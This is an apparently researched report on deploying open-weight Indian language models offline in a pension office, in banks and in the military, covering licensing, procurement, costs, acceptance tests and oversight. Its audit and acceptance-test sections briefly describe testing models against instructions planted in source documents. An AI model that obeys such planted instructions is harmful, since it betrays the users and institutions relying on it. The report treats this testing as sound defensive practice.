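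A connected server, either on its own premises or at the National Informatics Centre (NIC), would suit the pension department. The department has no secret files, and its clerks need new circulars the day they come out.

### Getting the weights, and something to sign

AIKosh and Hugging Face both list EKA-1, so the department can download the files from both sites and compare their fingerprints. A match shows that nobody has altered just one of the copies. The department should then keep the files, because the developer can take the model down.

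The Apache 2.0 licence on ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models grants users rights to the contributors' patents but offers no warranty, so a user whose model gives wrong answers can't claim against ZenteiQ under it. Business Standard and Evertiq reported the release of EKA-1's weights but didn't name the licence. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses or restrict large companies, so the department's lawyers should read the licence that comes with the exact version the department downloads. If the model is built on another, as Gnani's is, they should check both licences.

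A bank that simply downloads EKA-1 also gets no supplier contract of the kind described in the RBI's draft model guidance. *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (RBI, 2026), published in draft on 24 June (DSCI, 2026), says that a contract for an outside model should provide technical documents, audit rights for the bank and its supervisor, and arrangements for continuity and exit. The bank could buy support from Soket or a company like Pennant and write these terms into that agreement. Under the draft, if a supplier doesn't disclose enough, the bank should compensate, for example by limiting what it uses the model for. The final version may differ on these details.

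The General Financial Rules of 2017 require government departments to buy through the Government e-Marketplace, an official shopping site, whenever it offers what they need. Otherwise departments normally invite open bids, and they must give a special justification for buying from a single named supplier. The weights cost nothing, so the department is buying servers and support. It shouldn't need to name EKA-1 in the tender, because it can describe the task and let bidders propose EKA-1, Sarvam's models or Gemma.

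Contracts usually go to the cheapest bid that meets the technical conditions. The department therefore has to put its acceptance test and pass mark in the tender, or it may have to pay for a system that its clerks can't use. Indian procurement policy also favours suppliers whose products have at least 50 per cent local content, a level that is hard to reach with a server built around American GPUs.

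### What 500 users cost

Hardware costs less than staff. Suppose each of the 500 clerks asks 20 questions a day on 250 working days, for a total of 2.5 million questions a year. For each question, the model processes about 5,000 tokens of passages and generates a 500-token answer.

Over an eight-hour day, the system receives one question every three seconds on average. If the busiest minutes bring three times as many and each answer takes 20 seconds, about 20 people are waiting at once. A single 80 GB card has enough memory for this, and a second one keeps the service going if the first fails.

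The prices below are assumptions, and real quotations will differ a good deal from them. A lakh is 100,000 rupees and a crore is 10 million.

| Airgapped system for 500 users | Assumption | ₹ lakh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Server with two 80 GB cards | ₹80 lakh, spread over five years | 16 |
| Test machine with one card | ₹40 lakh, spread over five years | 8 |
| Repairs and spares | 10% of the purchase price each year | 12 |
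| Power and cooling | 4.5 kW all year at ₹10 a kilowatt-hour | 4 |
| Three staff | ₹20 lakh each | 60 |
| Yearly security audit | | 10 |
| Total | | 110 |

The total is about ₹22,000 per user per year, or ₹4.40 a question. More than half pays for the people who load circulars, manage permissions, test updates and read the logs. The air gap accounts for roughly ₹32 lakh, assuming a connected office could manage with two staff and rent a test machine for a few hours when needed.

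The cards would be idle most of the time, since the office is open for about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. At the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised rate of around ₹66 a GPU-hour, renting two cards for those working hours would cost ₹2.6 lakh, while the department's own server costs ₹16 lakh a year before repairs. But the subsidy is mainly for people developing AI, so the department might have to pay a higher commercial rate. If the clerks made little use of the system, asking only two questions a day each, the cost per question would rise to about ₹44.

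A hosted service can cost much less than an airgapped system or more, depending on how the provider charges. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 mini in August 2025, it charged $0.25 for a million tokens read and $2 for a million written. At ₹90 to the dollar, the clerks' questions would cost about ₹5 lakh a year. One employee and a smaller audit would add ₹25 lakh, bringing the total to ₹30 lakh, little more than a quarter of the airgapped cost. But OpenAI's business subscription cost $25 per user per month in 2025 on a yearly contract. For 500 users, that comes to ₹135 lakh a year, which is more than the airgapped system costs.

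Prices have probably changed since then, and the subscription gave access to much stronger models. An airgapped model would still cost a department about ₹80 lakh a year more than paying by the token. That seems a lot to protect published pension rules but reasonable for a bank's fraud investigations. The extra cost per person also falls quickly as the number of users grows, because a thousand users could probably share the same two cards and three staff.

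For a small cooperative bank, even ₹110 lakh is too much. FREE-AI proposes "landing zones", shared AI computers that such banks would rent as needed, with each bank's data kept separate. A small bank would then rely on a shared operator it trusts instead of an air gap.

### The security audit

Before the pilot, an outside auditor should examine the server, the chat page and the permission checks. Government departments normally use an auditor approved by CERT-In, and NIC has long asked for such an audit before it hosts an application. The auditor should also run tests that an ordinary website audit wouldn't cover, such as planting an instruction to the model in a circular or asking the model about a file that the user may not open.

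After the audit, organisations must still follow CERT-In's directions of April 2022, which require them to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them and to keep system logs in India for 180 days. Organisations must also set their clocks by official time servers, which an airgapped machine can't reach. It would need another accurate time source, such as a satellite receiver, so that investigators can match its logs with those of other systems.

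### An acceptance test with a pass mark

The department should write its own test questions and keep them from the bidders, who could otherwise tune their systems to the test. The best questions come from real messages between clerks, with names removed. Experienced clerks then write the correct answer to each question and note the circular it comes from.

| What the test checks | Example | Questions in each language | Needed to pass |
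|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right rule | पारिवारिक पेंशन के लिए कौन-से दस्तावेज़ चाहिए? (Which documents does a family pension need?) | 200 | 180 |
| Messages typed in Latin letters | Pensioner ki death ke baad family pension kab se milegi? (From when does the family pension start after the pensioner's death?) | 50 | 45 |
| Admitting that the files have no answer | या परिपत्रात प्रवास भत्त्याचा दर दिला आहे का? (Does this circular give the travel allowance rate?) | 50 | 45 |
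| Ignoring a cancelled circular | जीवन प्रमाण पत्र जमा करने की अंतिम तारीख क्या है? (What is the last date for submitting the life certificate?) | 30 | 30 |
| Respecting permissions | திரு. ராமனின் ஓய்வூதியத் தொகை எவ்வளவு? (How much is Mr Raman's pension?) from a clerk who may not see his file | 50 | 50 |
| Resisting hidden instructions | An ordinary question whose source contains a planted command | 20 | 18 |

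An answer counts as correct only if it is accurate, cites the right circular and is in the same language as the question. If the pilot leaves out real personal files, the permission row needs a few dummy ones. The system must score perfectly on cancelled circulars and permissions because the search program enforces both before any text reaches the model, so a single failure means something is broken.

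Every language has to pass separately, or Tamil-speaking pensioners could get the wrong letters despite a good average.

The first row needs 200 questions because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a system answers 180 of 200 correctly, its true accuracy probably lies between 85 and 93 per cent. With 18 right out of 20, the range would be about 70 to 97 per cent. The full test has 1,200 questions over three languages. Marking them at three minutes each takes 60 hours, which is little work compared with a five-year contract.

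A pass mark of 90 per cent allows the system some mistakes, because a clerk checks every draft. If one answer in five were wrong, the clerks would have to look everything up again. The department should also have a few clerks answer the same questions without the model. If they score only 85 per cent, a model that scores 88 may still be worth having, and the department could set a lower pass mark before it opens the bids.

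Under the RBI's draft, a bank's model should also give similar results for similar inputs. The bank could check this by asking some questions in three different wordings and counting how often the answers disagree. The draft calls for tests with abnormal and hostile inputs, and with data that the model hasn't seen before. The person who validates the model must not be the one who developed it, owns it or uses it.

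EKA-1 might well fail this test, given its scores of 86.0 on reading passages in Indian languages and 72.6 on following instructions. These scores are hard to compare with a 90 per cent pass mark because the marking differs, and Soket's next training stage may improve them. But a department shouldn't lower the pass mark because the model is Indian. It could instead accept the system for Hindi alone, have the program show only the relevant passage in Marathi and Tamil, or run another bidder's model on the same server.

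### The pilot, and the years after it

A model that passes the test can still be useless in practice, for instance because it is too slow when everybody uses it at once. The department could run a two-month pilot in which 50 clerks use the system and 50 others handle similar letters without it. It should measure the time per letter and the errors that supervisors find in both groups, and count how many clerks are still using the system in the last week. It should decide before the pilot what saving would justify the cost.

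At a cost of ₹22,000 per user per year and an assumed ₹250 an hour for a clerk's time, the system has to save each clerk about 88 hours a year to break even, or 21 minutes a working day. That is about one minute for each of the 20 questions, which seems achievable, but the pilot's measurements have to include the time clerks spend checking drafts.

Once the system is in use, someone must be able to turn it off. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the RBI's draft required this for every AI model that produces harmful or erroneous output. Under the final guidance, people should still be able to intervene and to override, suspend or deactivate a model. Staff with their own server can always do that. Having a substitute ready is harder, and the draft mentions manual work and backup arrangements. The pension department would need to keep an ordinary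 keyword search of its circulars.

A local copy also removes a risk identified in the draft, that an outside company may update a model and change its behaviour without warning. When a bank replaces its own copy, the draft requires an assessment of the likely effects, and a material change requires new validation and approval. Switching to the version of EKA-1 that Soket is now training would surely count as a material change. After retiring the old version, the bank would have to keep it on its list of models for at least ten years.

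### Has business AI failed to take off?

Krishnan said at the November launch that enterprise AI "hasn't really taken off" in India and that models for airgapped use would help. Adoption in finance was low in early 2025. The RBI surveyed 612 banks and other lenders and found that only 127, about 21 per cent, used or were developing AI. Many of the rest were small, and none of the smallest urban cooperative banks reported using AI. Large banks used it more, but mostly in simple forms.

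A more detailed survey of 76 mostly large institutions found that two-thirds were exploring generative AI. Most of their projects were experiments, such as internal chatbots for staff.

The situation has changed since, at least for large companies. On 1 December 2026, Business Standard headlines reported ₹120 crore of savings from AI in half a year at the lender Aditya Birla Capital, and a figure of ₹1,000 crore for AI-led savings at Axis Bank. These are the companies' own figures and may include older kinds of AI, but they suggest the technology has taken off. The regulator isn't holding banks back either. In August, RBI governor Sanjay Malhotra urged them to adopt AI responsibly and with a clear purpose (IANS, 2026).

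The RBI's surveys only partly support the second half of Krishnan's argument. Institutions named data privacy and cybersecurity among their main risks, and avoided using generative AI with customers partly because the data was sensitive. Running a model on a bank's own machines helps with these concerns. But the institutions also worried about bias and about decisions they couldn't explain, which are just as likely on an isolated server.

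Institutions told the RBI that the obstacles to wider use of AI were a shortage of skilled people, high costs, poor data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty. An airgapped system makes several of these worse, since the bank needs its own chips and specialists. Some institutions also feared that anything they bought would soon be obsolete, which is a bigger problem with a server meant to last five years than with a monthly subscription. About 35 per cent of respondents used the public cloud, which they liked because it was cheap and easy to expand.

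The surveys also suggest that many banks aren't ready to run a model on an airgapped network, where they would have to do all the logging and monitoring themselves. Of the 127 institutions with AI, only 18 per cent kept audit logs, 21 per cent watched for models becoming less accurate as data changed, and 14 per cent monitored performance in real time.

The government told parliament in August that its hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes and 20 AI solutions deployed in public institutions. The reply, as ANI reported it, didn't name the 20 or explain how many people used them or where they ran. FREE-AI gives the Mission's goal as at least 25 high-impact applications, so 20 is a respectable number. All 20 predate the November models. They show that public bodies will adopt AI, but not whether an air gap makes them more willing to.

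CERT-In uses open models, including Sarvam's, to look for software flaws, which is a better example of civil demand for locally controlled models. Neither EKA-1 nor Dhīr has a publicly named civil pilot yet. Krishnan may be right about some banks and ministries with very sensitive data. For most firms, a lack of money and skilled staff explains the slow start better than a lack of offline models.

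### The state as funder, investor and customer

The Indian government helped to pay for EKA-1, owns or will own part of its maker, Soket, and may become one of the company's largest customers. According to FREE-AI, the IndiaAI Mission gives 40 per cent of its computing support as a grant and provides the other 60 per cent in return for equity, through debentures that can convert into shares. Soket was among the first four companies the Mission selected on these terms.

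On 1 December Soket announced a $27 million funding round led by the Mission. The other investors were Bajaj Finance's Finserv Intelligence, Pennant, Finvolve and India Accelerator. Neither Business Standard nor Evertiq reported how much the Mission invested or the size of its stake.

If Pennant's announced $2 million was its part of this round, the other four investors put in $25 million. A lead investor usually contributes the most, so the Mission's share would probably be at least $6.25 million, or about ₹56 crore. Converted computing support for EKA-1 would account for little of that. The model's final training run used about 794,000 GPU-hours, which cost ₹5.2 crore at the subsidised rate, and 60 per cent of this is about ₹3 crore. The Mission therefore probably invested cash or counted support for Soket's next, much larger model, which EKA-1 is already helping to train.

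The state has good reasons to invest. Few private investors would fund an Indian model that trails free foreign ones. As a shareholder, the government can also insist on terms a customer can't, such as receiving the source code and weights if the company fails. Public money also allows Soket to keep releasing its weights, so even departments that never deal with the company can use them.

The conflict of interest arises in procurement. If officials tell departments to avoid foreign models, as one suggested in November, they raise the value of a company that the state partly owns. MeitY is also the parent ministry of both NIC, which might host the model, and CERT-In, which approves the auditors. These ties would give a losing bidder reason to suspect that officials had approved a bad model, though they don't show that anyone would.

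Bajaj Finance, a large lender regulated by the RBI, is in a similar position because it has invested in Soket and might use EKA-1. The RBI insists on independent validation, which helps here if the people who test the model have no part in the investment.

Ministries could protect themselves in the same way, with a tender open to any model, an acceptance test run by a university or another body outside MeitY, and published scores for every bidder. These steps would cost very little. If EKA-1 won on those terms, the result would promote Soket much better than an order from the government, which owns part of the company.

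## What the armed forces need and what they have adopted

The Indian Army already uses an AI platform that it describes as airgapped, and the three services have a five-year agreement with Sarvam to build more AI tools. None of the services has publicly reported testing or buying EKA-1 or either Dhīr model. Much of what the forces want from AI, such as spotting targets in drone footage, needs other kinds of software.

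### Which military jobs suit a language model

A lot of military work is paperwork. A quartermaster looks up a part number, an intelligence officer condenses sixty patrol reports into one page for a brigade commander, and a staff officer drafts a movement order. A language model can help with all of these tasks, and the user can check its answer against the source before acting on it.

Translation is also a natural use, but the official claims for EKA-1 cover only English and India's 22 scheduled languages. Those include Urdu, Punjabi and Nepali, but not Mandarin, Tibetan or Burmese, which matter on the northern and eastern borders. Soket trained EKA-1 on 39 languages, so the model may handle some of these too. A Chinese open-weight model would probably translate Mandarin better, and on an airgapped network it couldn't send the text outside.

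Processing sensor data requires faster software than a language model. A drone camera typically records 30 frames a second, while EKA-1 on an ordinary desktop computer could write at most about 37 tokens a second, or little more than one token per frame. Armies instead use specialised networks that mark the vehicles in each frame without writing text. Radar tracking, missile defence and drone control need similarly fast software, and a delay or an invented detail could kill someone.

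In April 2026 the Economic Times reported that Sarvam and other Indian AI companies were in advanced talks with the defence ministry about a ₹300 crore centre of excellence for military AI. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026), which relays the report, says the forces need much more than language models. It says they mainly need to process data on an industrial scale for command, communications, surveillance and reconnaissance, and for faster targeting.

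Business Today attributes this assessment to the centre itself, but the centre was still under negotiation, so the assessment more likely came from the people planning it. TelecomLive's *Art of AI war*, which seems to reproduce the opening of the same report, cites officials with knowledge of the talks. The proposed centre doesn't appear to have opened since. It is separate from the AI centre in Pune run by the state-owned defence company Bharat Electronics. The defence minister inaugurated that centre in February, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Hon'ble Raksha Mantri inaugurates Centre of Excellence for AI in BEL* (2026).

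The assessment fits what the forces have done so far. During Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, the military used AI to combine sensor data and weapons feeds and identify enemy positions, Business Today reports. Other software analysed 26 years of weather data to help aim long-range weapons, and neither task required a language model.

The Army showed twelve AI systems at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe. Only two, a document platform and a program that marks trainees' exams, clearly work with text. The others include face recognition, vehicle tracking, a device that detects when a driver is falling asleep, and a system that forecasts avalanches, floods and landslides three to seven days ahead.

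The Navy wants a single family of models for both kinds of work. In a challenge published by iDEX, it asks companies for a model that takes in text, images, audio and sensor readings, in three versions. Compressed models would do office work on ordinary processors, a full-size one would run on GPUs, and small specialised ones would handle sensor data, autonomous vehicles and swarms of drones. EKA-1 or Dhīr might be a starting point for the office version, but the specialised models are much further from anything Soket or ZenteiQ has released.

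### Project Ekam

Ekam, the Army's document platform, is the clearest case of a language-model service in Indian military use. Defence minister Rajnath Singh launched it on 28 November 2025 at the Chanakya Defence Dialogue, the Army's conference in Delhi. The official account on Singh's website, *Sashakt, Surakshit and Viksit Bharat goal aimed at building a nation*, calls it "AI as a Service". This means units use models on a shared platform without having to set up their own.

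India Strategic reported that Neuralix AI, a Bengaluru start-up, built Ekam for the Army with support from ADITI, a defence ministry scheme for advanced technology. The published accounts don't name the Army branch that runs it day to day.

The official account describes a platform that can host all open-source and Indian models, but doesn't name any. India Strategic describes a project centred on one Indian-built language model. Neuralix may have trained that model itself, or adapted a foreign open-weight model to military vocabulary, as Gnani adapted Nvidia's for Indian languages. The Army could settle the question by publishing a list of the models and their licences, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

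The accounts also differ on whether Ekam is airgapped. The Army called it an airgapped cloud in February. India Strategic wrote at the launch that the system supports "hybrid cloud environments" and securely integrates foreign cloud services and internet connectivity, which would rule out an air gap. Both descriptions could be true if Neuralix's software can run with or without outside connections and the Army installed it without them. The Army's description deserves more weight, since India Strategic's article reads like a company announcement and misspells the company's name in its headline.

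By February, when the Army listed Ekam as in use, the platform could also produce documents and presentations and had specialised bots for making images and other media. No one has published its number of users or sites, or any measure of its accuracy. Ekam is therefore evidence that the Army wants such a platform and can install one, but not that it saves officers time.

### Sarvam's Chanakya division

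Sarvam announced a business called Chanakya in March 2026. It is named after an ancient Indian strategist and is unrelated to the Army's conference. Firstpost's *Sarvam AI launches ‘Chanakya’ vertical for secure, mission-critical AI* (2026) quotes a company post offering "On-prem deployments in air-gapped environments" and agents for institutions that can't tolerate failures. Sarvam said it had been quietly building such systems for a year. Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils ‘Chanakya’ vertical for critical, high-security AI needs* (2026) adds that the products are for companies as well as defence.

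*India Eyes Homegrown AI for Defence* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that by May the defence ministry was discussing with Sarvam and BharatGen how Indian models could fit into its existing systems. On 27 October Sarvam announced its five-year agreement with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the Army, Navy and Air Force.

This is a memorandum of understanding, though some reports present it as a contract to supply AI. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) quotes the release, which calls it an "umbrella framework" for projects. The reports mention no order, price or delivery date. Each project will presumably need its own approval and funding, and some may never start. There is no public record of a specific military system that Chanakya has delivered.

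The agreement could cover military operations as well as paperwork. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support. The company's release, relayed in IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), also places the agreement within the ministry's plans for target acquisition and for combining data along the chain from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that hits it. People would still oversee operational decisions. Sarvam's tools for the work would include its 105-billion-parameter language model and its systems for maps and images.

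The release promises "sovereign infrastructure", which could mean an airgapped network or just servers in India. It also says doctrine and lessons from one service's projects can feed into the next. If Sarvam did this by fine-tuning one model on all three services' secret files, very few people would be cleared to use it. Sharing test questions and software instead would avoid that problem.

EKA-1 and Dhīr came out a week after this agreement. In November officials asked defence bodies to consider using the IndiaAI Mission's models, and Soket says it is developing EKA-1 for defence, but neither is evidence of a trial. A unit could still be testing one of the models without announcing it. Ekam's design should make this easy, because its staff could load the published weights onto hardware the Army already owns.

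### How a military purchase would proceed

Like a civil office, the forces would mainly buy servers, software and support. How they buy these depends partly on whether the defence ministry treats the purchase as capital or revenue. Capital purchases are new long-lasting assets, such as aircraft and radars. Revenue purchases keep the forces running and include spares, repairs and many services.

The Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020 was written for capital purchases. A service first sets out what the equipment must do, and the ministry formally accepts the need for it. Companies then submit bids, and the service checks their documents and tests the equipment, usually at the bidders' expense and in the terrain where troops will use it. Price negotiations come last.

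The ministry published a draft replacement on 10 February 2026, meant to speed this up. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Inviting comments on the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure* (2026) says that the 2020 rules stay in force until the ministry approves the new ones. It isn't clear whether the ministry has approved them. Delay was still a complaint in November, when Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) said that India has the money to modernise its forces but less time.

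Slow procurement is especially a problem for language models. If a service names EKA-1 in its requirements and signs a contract two years later, it will get a model that Soket has probably replaced twice. It would do better to specify the task and the test, and let the supplier install any newer model that passes.

The draft would also change who controls the technology. Janes reported that India would co-develop and own the intellectual property in the products it buys, and the law firm JSA (2026) notes that lasting access to this property is important for systems that depend on software. Under the IndiaAI Mission, by contrast, developers keep the intellectual property. The forces could run and fine-tune EKA-1 if they had its weights. To rebuild it, they would also need the training data, the training code and a lot of computing power, so a contract should state which of these they get.

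A document assistant is cheap enough that a service might treat it as a revenue purchase. Such purchases are governed by the Defence Procurement Manual, which the defence minister launched in October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. In June 2026 the minister raised the amounts that commanders can approve themselves. ANI's *Rajnath Singh Releases DFPDS-2026 for Rs 1.25 Lakh Crore Defence Boost* (2026) reports that these powers now cover revenue purchases worth more than ₹1.25 lakh crore (1.25 trillion rupees) a year, and that the limits for research and for Indian substitutes for imports have doubled. An Army command might therefore be able to buy a small airgapped server without waiting for approval from Delhi.

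If the product doesn't exist yet, a service can go through iDEX, the innovation programme behind the Navy's challenge. The service publishes a problem, start-ups propose solutions, and the winner gets a grant to build a prototype. ADITI, which funded Ekam's development, is the branch of iDEX for more ambitious projects, with grants of up to ₹25 crore. The winner of the Navy's challenge would also get its GPU time from the IndiaAI Mission.

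By March 2026 iDEX had worked with 676 start-ups, small companies and other innovators and signed 551 design and development contracts, according to the Press Information Bureau. These contracts pay for development, and the armed forces still have to order the finished product, so the number of contracts doesn't show what soldiers have.

### What the forces would have to test

In October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff and the head of DRDO, the defence ministry's research organisation, launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) reports that the framework defines criteria for each principle, and that there are separate guidelines for developers on how to meet them. Two ministry bodies, the Defence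 AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, guide the adoption of AI more generally (Gowri, 2025).

It is unclear how binding ETAI is. The Government of India's *AI in the military domain*, a submission to the United Nations written after the launch, said that India "is developing" the framework. JSA concedes that the framework's principles may look abstract. Public summaries don't contain pass marks or a rule that failing systems must stay out of service.

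ETAI is risk-based, according to Vision IAS's *AI and Defence* (2024), so a system that could do more harm should face harder tests. The table illustrates what the five principles would plausibly require of two very different systems, but these are not ETAI's own tests.

| ETAI principle | Assistant that searches repair manuals | System that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Gives the figure from the current edition | Works at night, in dust and against decoys |
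| Safety and security | Ignores instructions planted in a document | Warns the operator when someone is feeding it false sensor data |
| Transparency | Shows the source page | Shows which sensor saw what, when, and how certain the match is |
| Fairness | Works as well in Tamil as in Hindi | Doesn't treat local dress or farm vehicles as signs of a threat |
| Privacy | Hides medical and personnel files from other staff | Limits the data it keeps on civilians |

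The assistant's tests would look much like the pension department's, with a few hundred questions and a pass mark of around 90 per cent. A score like that would be useless for a targeting system, because real targets are rare. Suppose that a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. If p is the share of vehicles that are launchers, s the share of launchers it recognises and f the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags, then

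share of alerts that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With these numbers, the result is 16 per cent. The system finds 19 launchers and also flags about 100 trucks, buses and tractors.

For nine in ten alerts to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 4,700 harmless vehicles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, testers would need to run it on roughly 14,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. They would also have to repeat the test in different terrain, since a system that works in the Rajasthan desert may fail in the forests of Arunachal Pradesh.

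India's usual answer to such errors is human oversight. In its UN submission, India calls human judgement essential and says that the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, apply fully to military AI. But officers need time to exercise that judgement. An officer who spends five minutes on each of the 119 alerts needs almost ten hours. During an attack, the officer may have ten minutes and will probably approve whatever the system ranks highest. A realistic trial would test the officer and the system together under time pressure, and count how many mistakes deliberately planted in the system's output the officer catches.

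One kind of system can easily be used as the other. A commander who uses an assistant to summarise reports on three enemy positions can then ask it which to strike first. The model will probably answer fluently, though nobody has tested it for that purpose. India told the UN that any rules should apply to uses of AI and not to the technology itself, which is a good principle here. The Army could approve an assistant for named tasks, block questions about choosing targets where it can, and check the logs for any that get through.

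A foreign supplier might impose its own limits on how its models are used. Business Today recounts how Anthropic's objection to the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States led to a public dispute with the Pentagon. The Indian forces would not want an American company to decide what their software may do in a war. But if they run a model under a licence like Apache 2.0, their own rules are the only limit, so they need tests like these more.

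### Using a model in the field

A headquarters chooses to air-gap its systems for secrecy, but a patrol or a mountain post may have no usable connection. It can then use AI only if the model runs on equipment it has with it.

Even over a slow link, a post could use a model on an airgapped server at divisional headquarters instead of running one locally. The server would hold and search the documents, so only the question and the answer would cross the military's own encrypted network. A Hindi question of 100 characters and an answer of 1,000 take up about 3 KB, which a very slow radio link of 9,600 bits a second can carry in under three seconds.

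Jamming is a better reason to carry the model, because an enemy can jam even a fast connection. Jammers are now small and common. Majumdar reports in *Indian Army, Navy to procure domestically built handheld C-UAS* that both services have ordered handheld jammers to disrupt drones. India's opponents can buy similar equipment. Troops may also have to stay off the radio because an enemy can locate them by their transmissions. A model on a laptop works during radio silence, as does Dhīr on a phone with its radios switched off.

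Electricity limits how large that model can be. Some Army sites in Ladakh are off the power grid and depend on diesel generators. The airgapped system costed for the pension department draws 4.5 kW, including cooling. A generator that burns 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour would use about 32 litres a day to run it, and trucks would have to bring that fuel up mountain roads. A laptop drawing 100 watts for eight hours would use about a quarter of a litre of diesel.

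A larger garrison could power the server. At Chushul, 4,500 metres up, the state power company NTPC has built a hydrogen microgrid for the Army to replace diesel generators. According to Rajnath Singh's website, this saves 1,500 tonnes of carbon emissions a year. If that is all carbon dioxide from diesel, the saving is roughly 560,000 litres of fuel a year, and the server would use about 2 per cent of that amount. Cooling would be harder than in Delhi, because the air there is more than a third thinner than at sea level and carries away less heat. Cold also drains phone and laptop batteries quickly, and charging most lithium batteries below freezing damages them.

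The Army's AI-in-a-Box, a portable computer that runs models without a network connection, is meant for remote and classified sites. It would probably suit a command vehicle or a battalion headquarters. In February, the Army listed it among its applications in use, but it hasn't published the box's power consumption, the models it runs or the units that have it. There is no public record of an Indian unit using a language model in combat.

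The enemy may also capture any device near the front, possibly while it is switched on and headquarters cannot reach it, so each device needs its own safeguards. It could keep its encryption key in a separate chip that a soldier can wipe by holding down a button, which would instantly make all the documents unreadable. It could also lock itself after a set number of days unless someone renews it with a physical key kept at the base.

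Choosing the time limit is difficult. If a device locks after three days, a patrol delayed five days by a snowstorm will lose its maps and medical instructions when it most needs them. If it locks after thirty days, whoever captures it has a month to try to get in. The Army could set different limits for different files, so that secret orders lock within a day or two and the first-aid manual, which is not secret, never locks.
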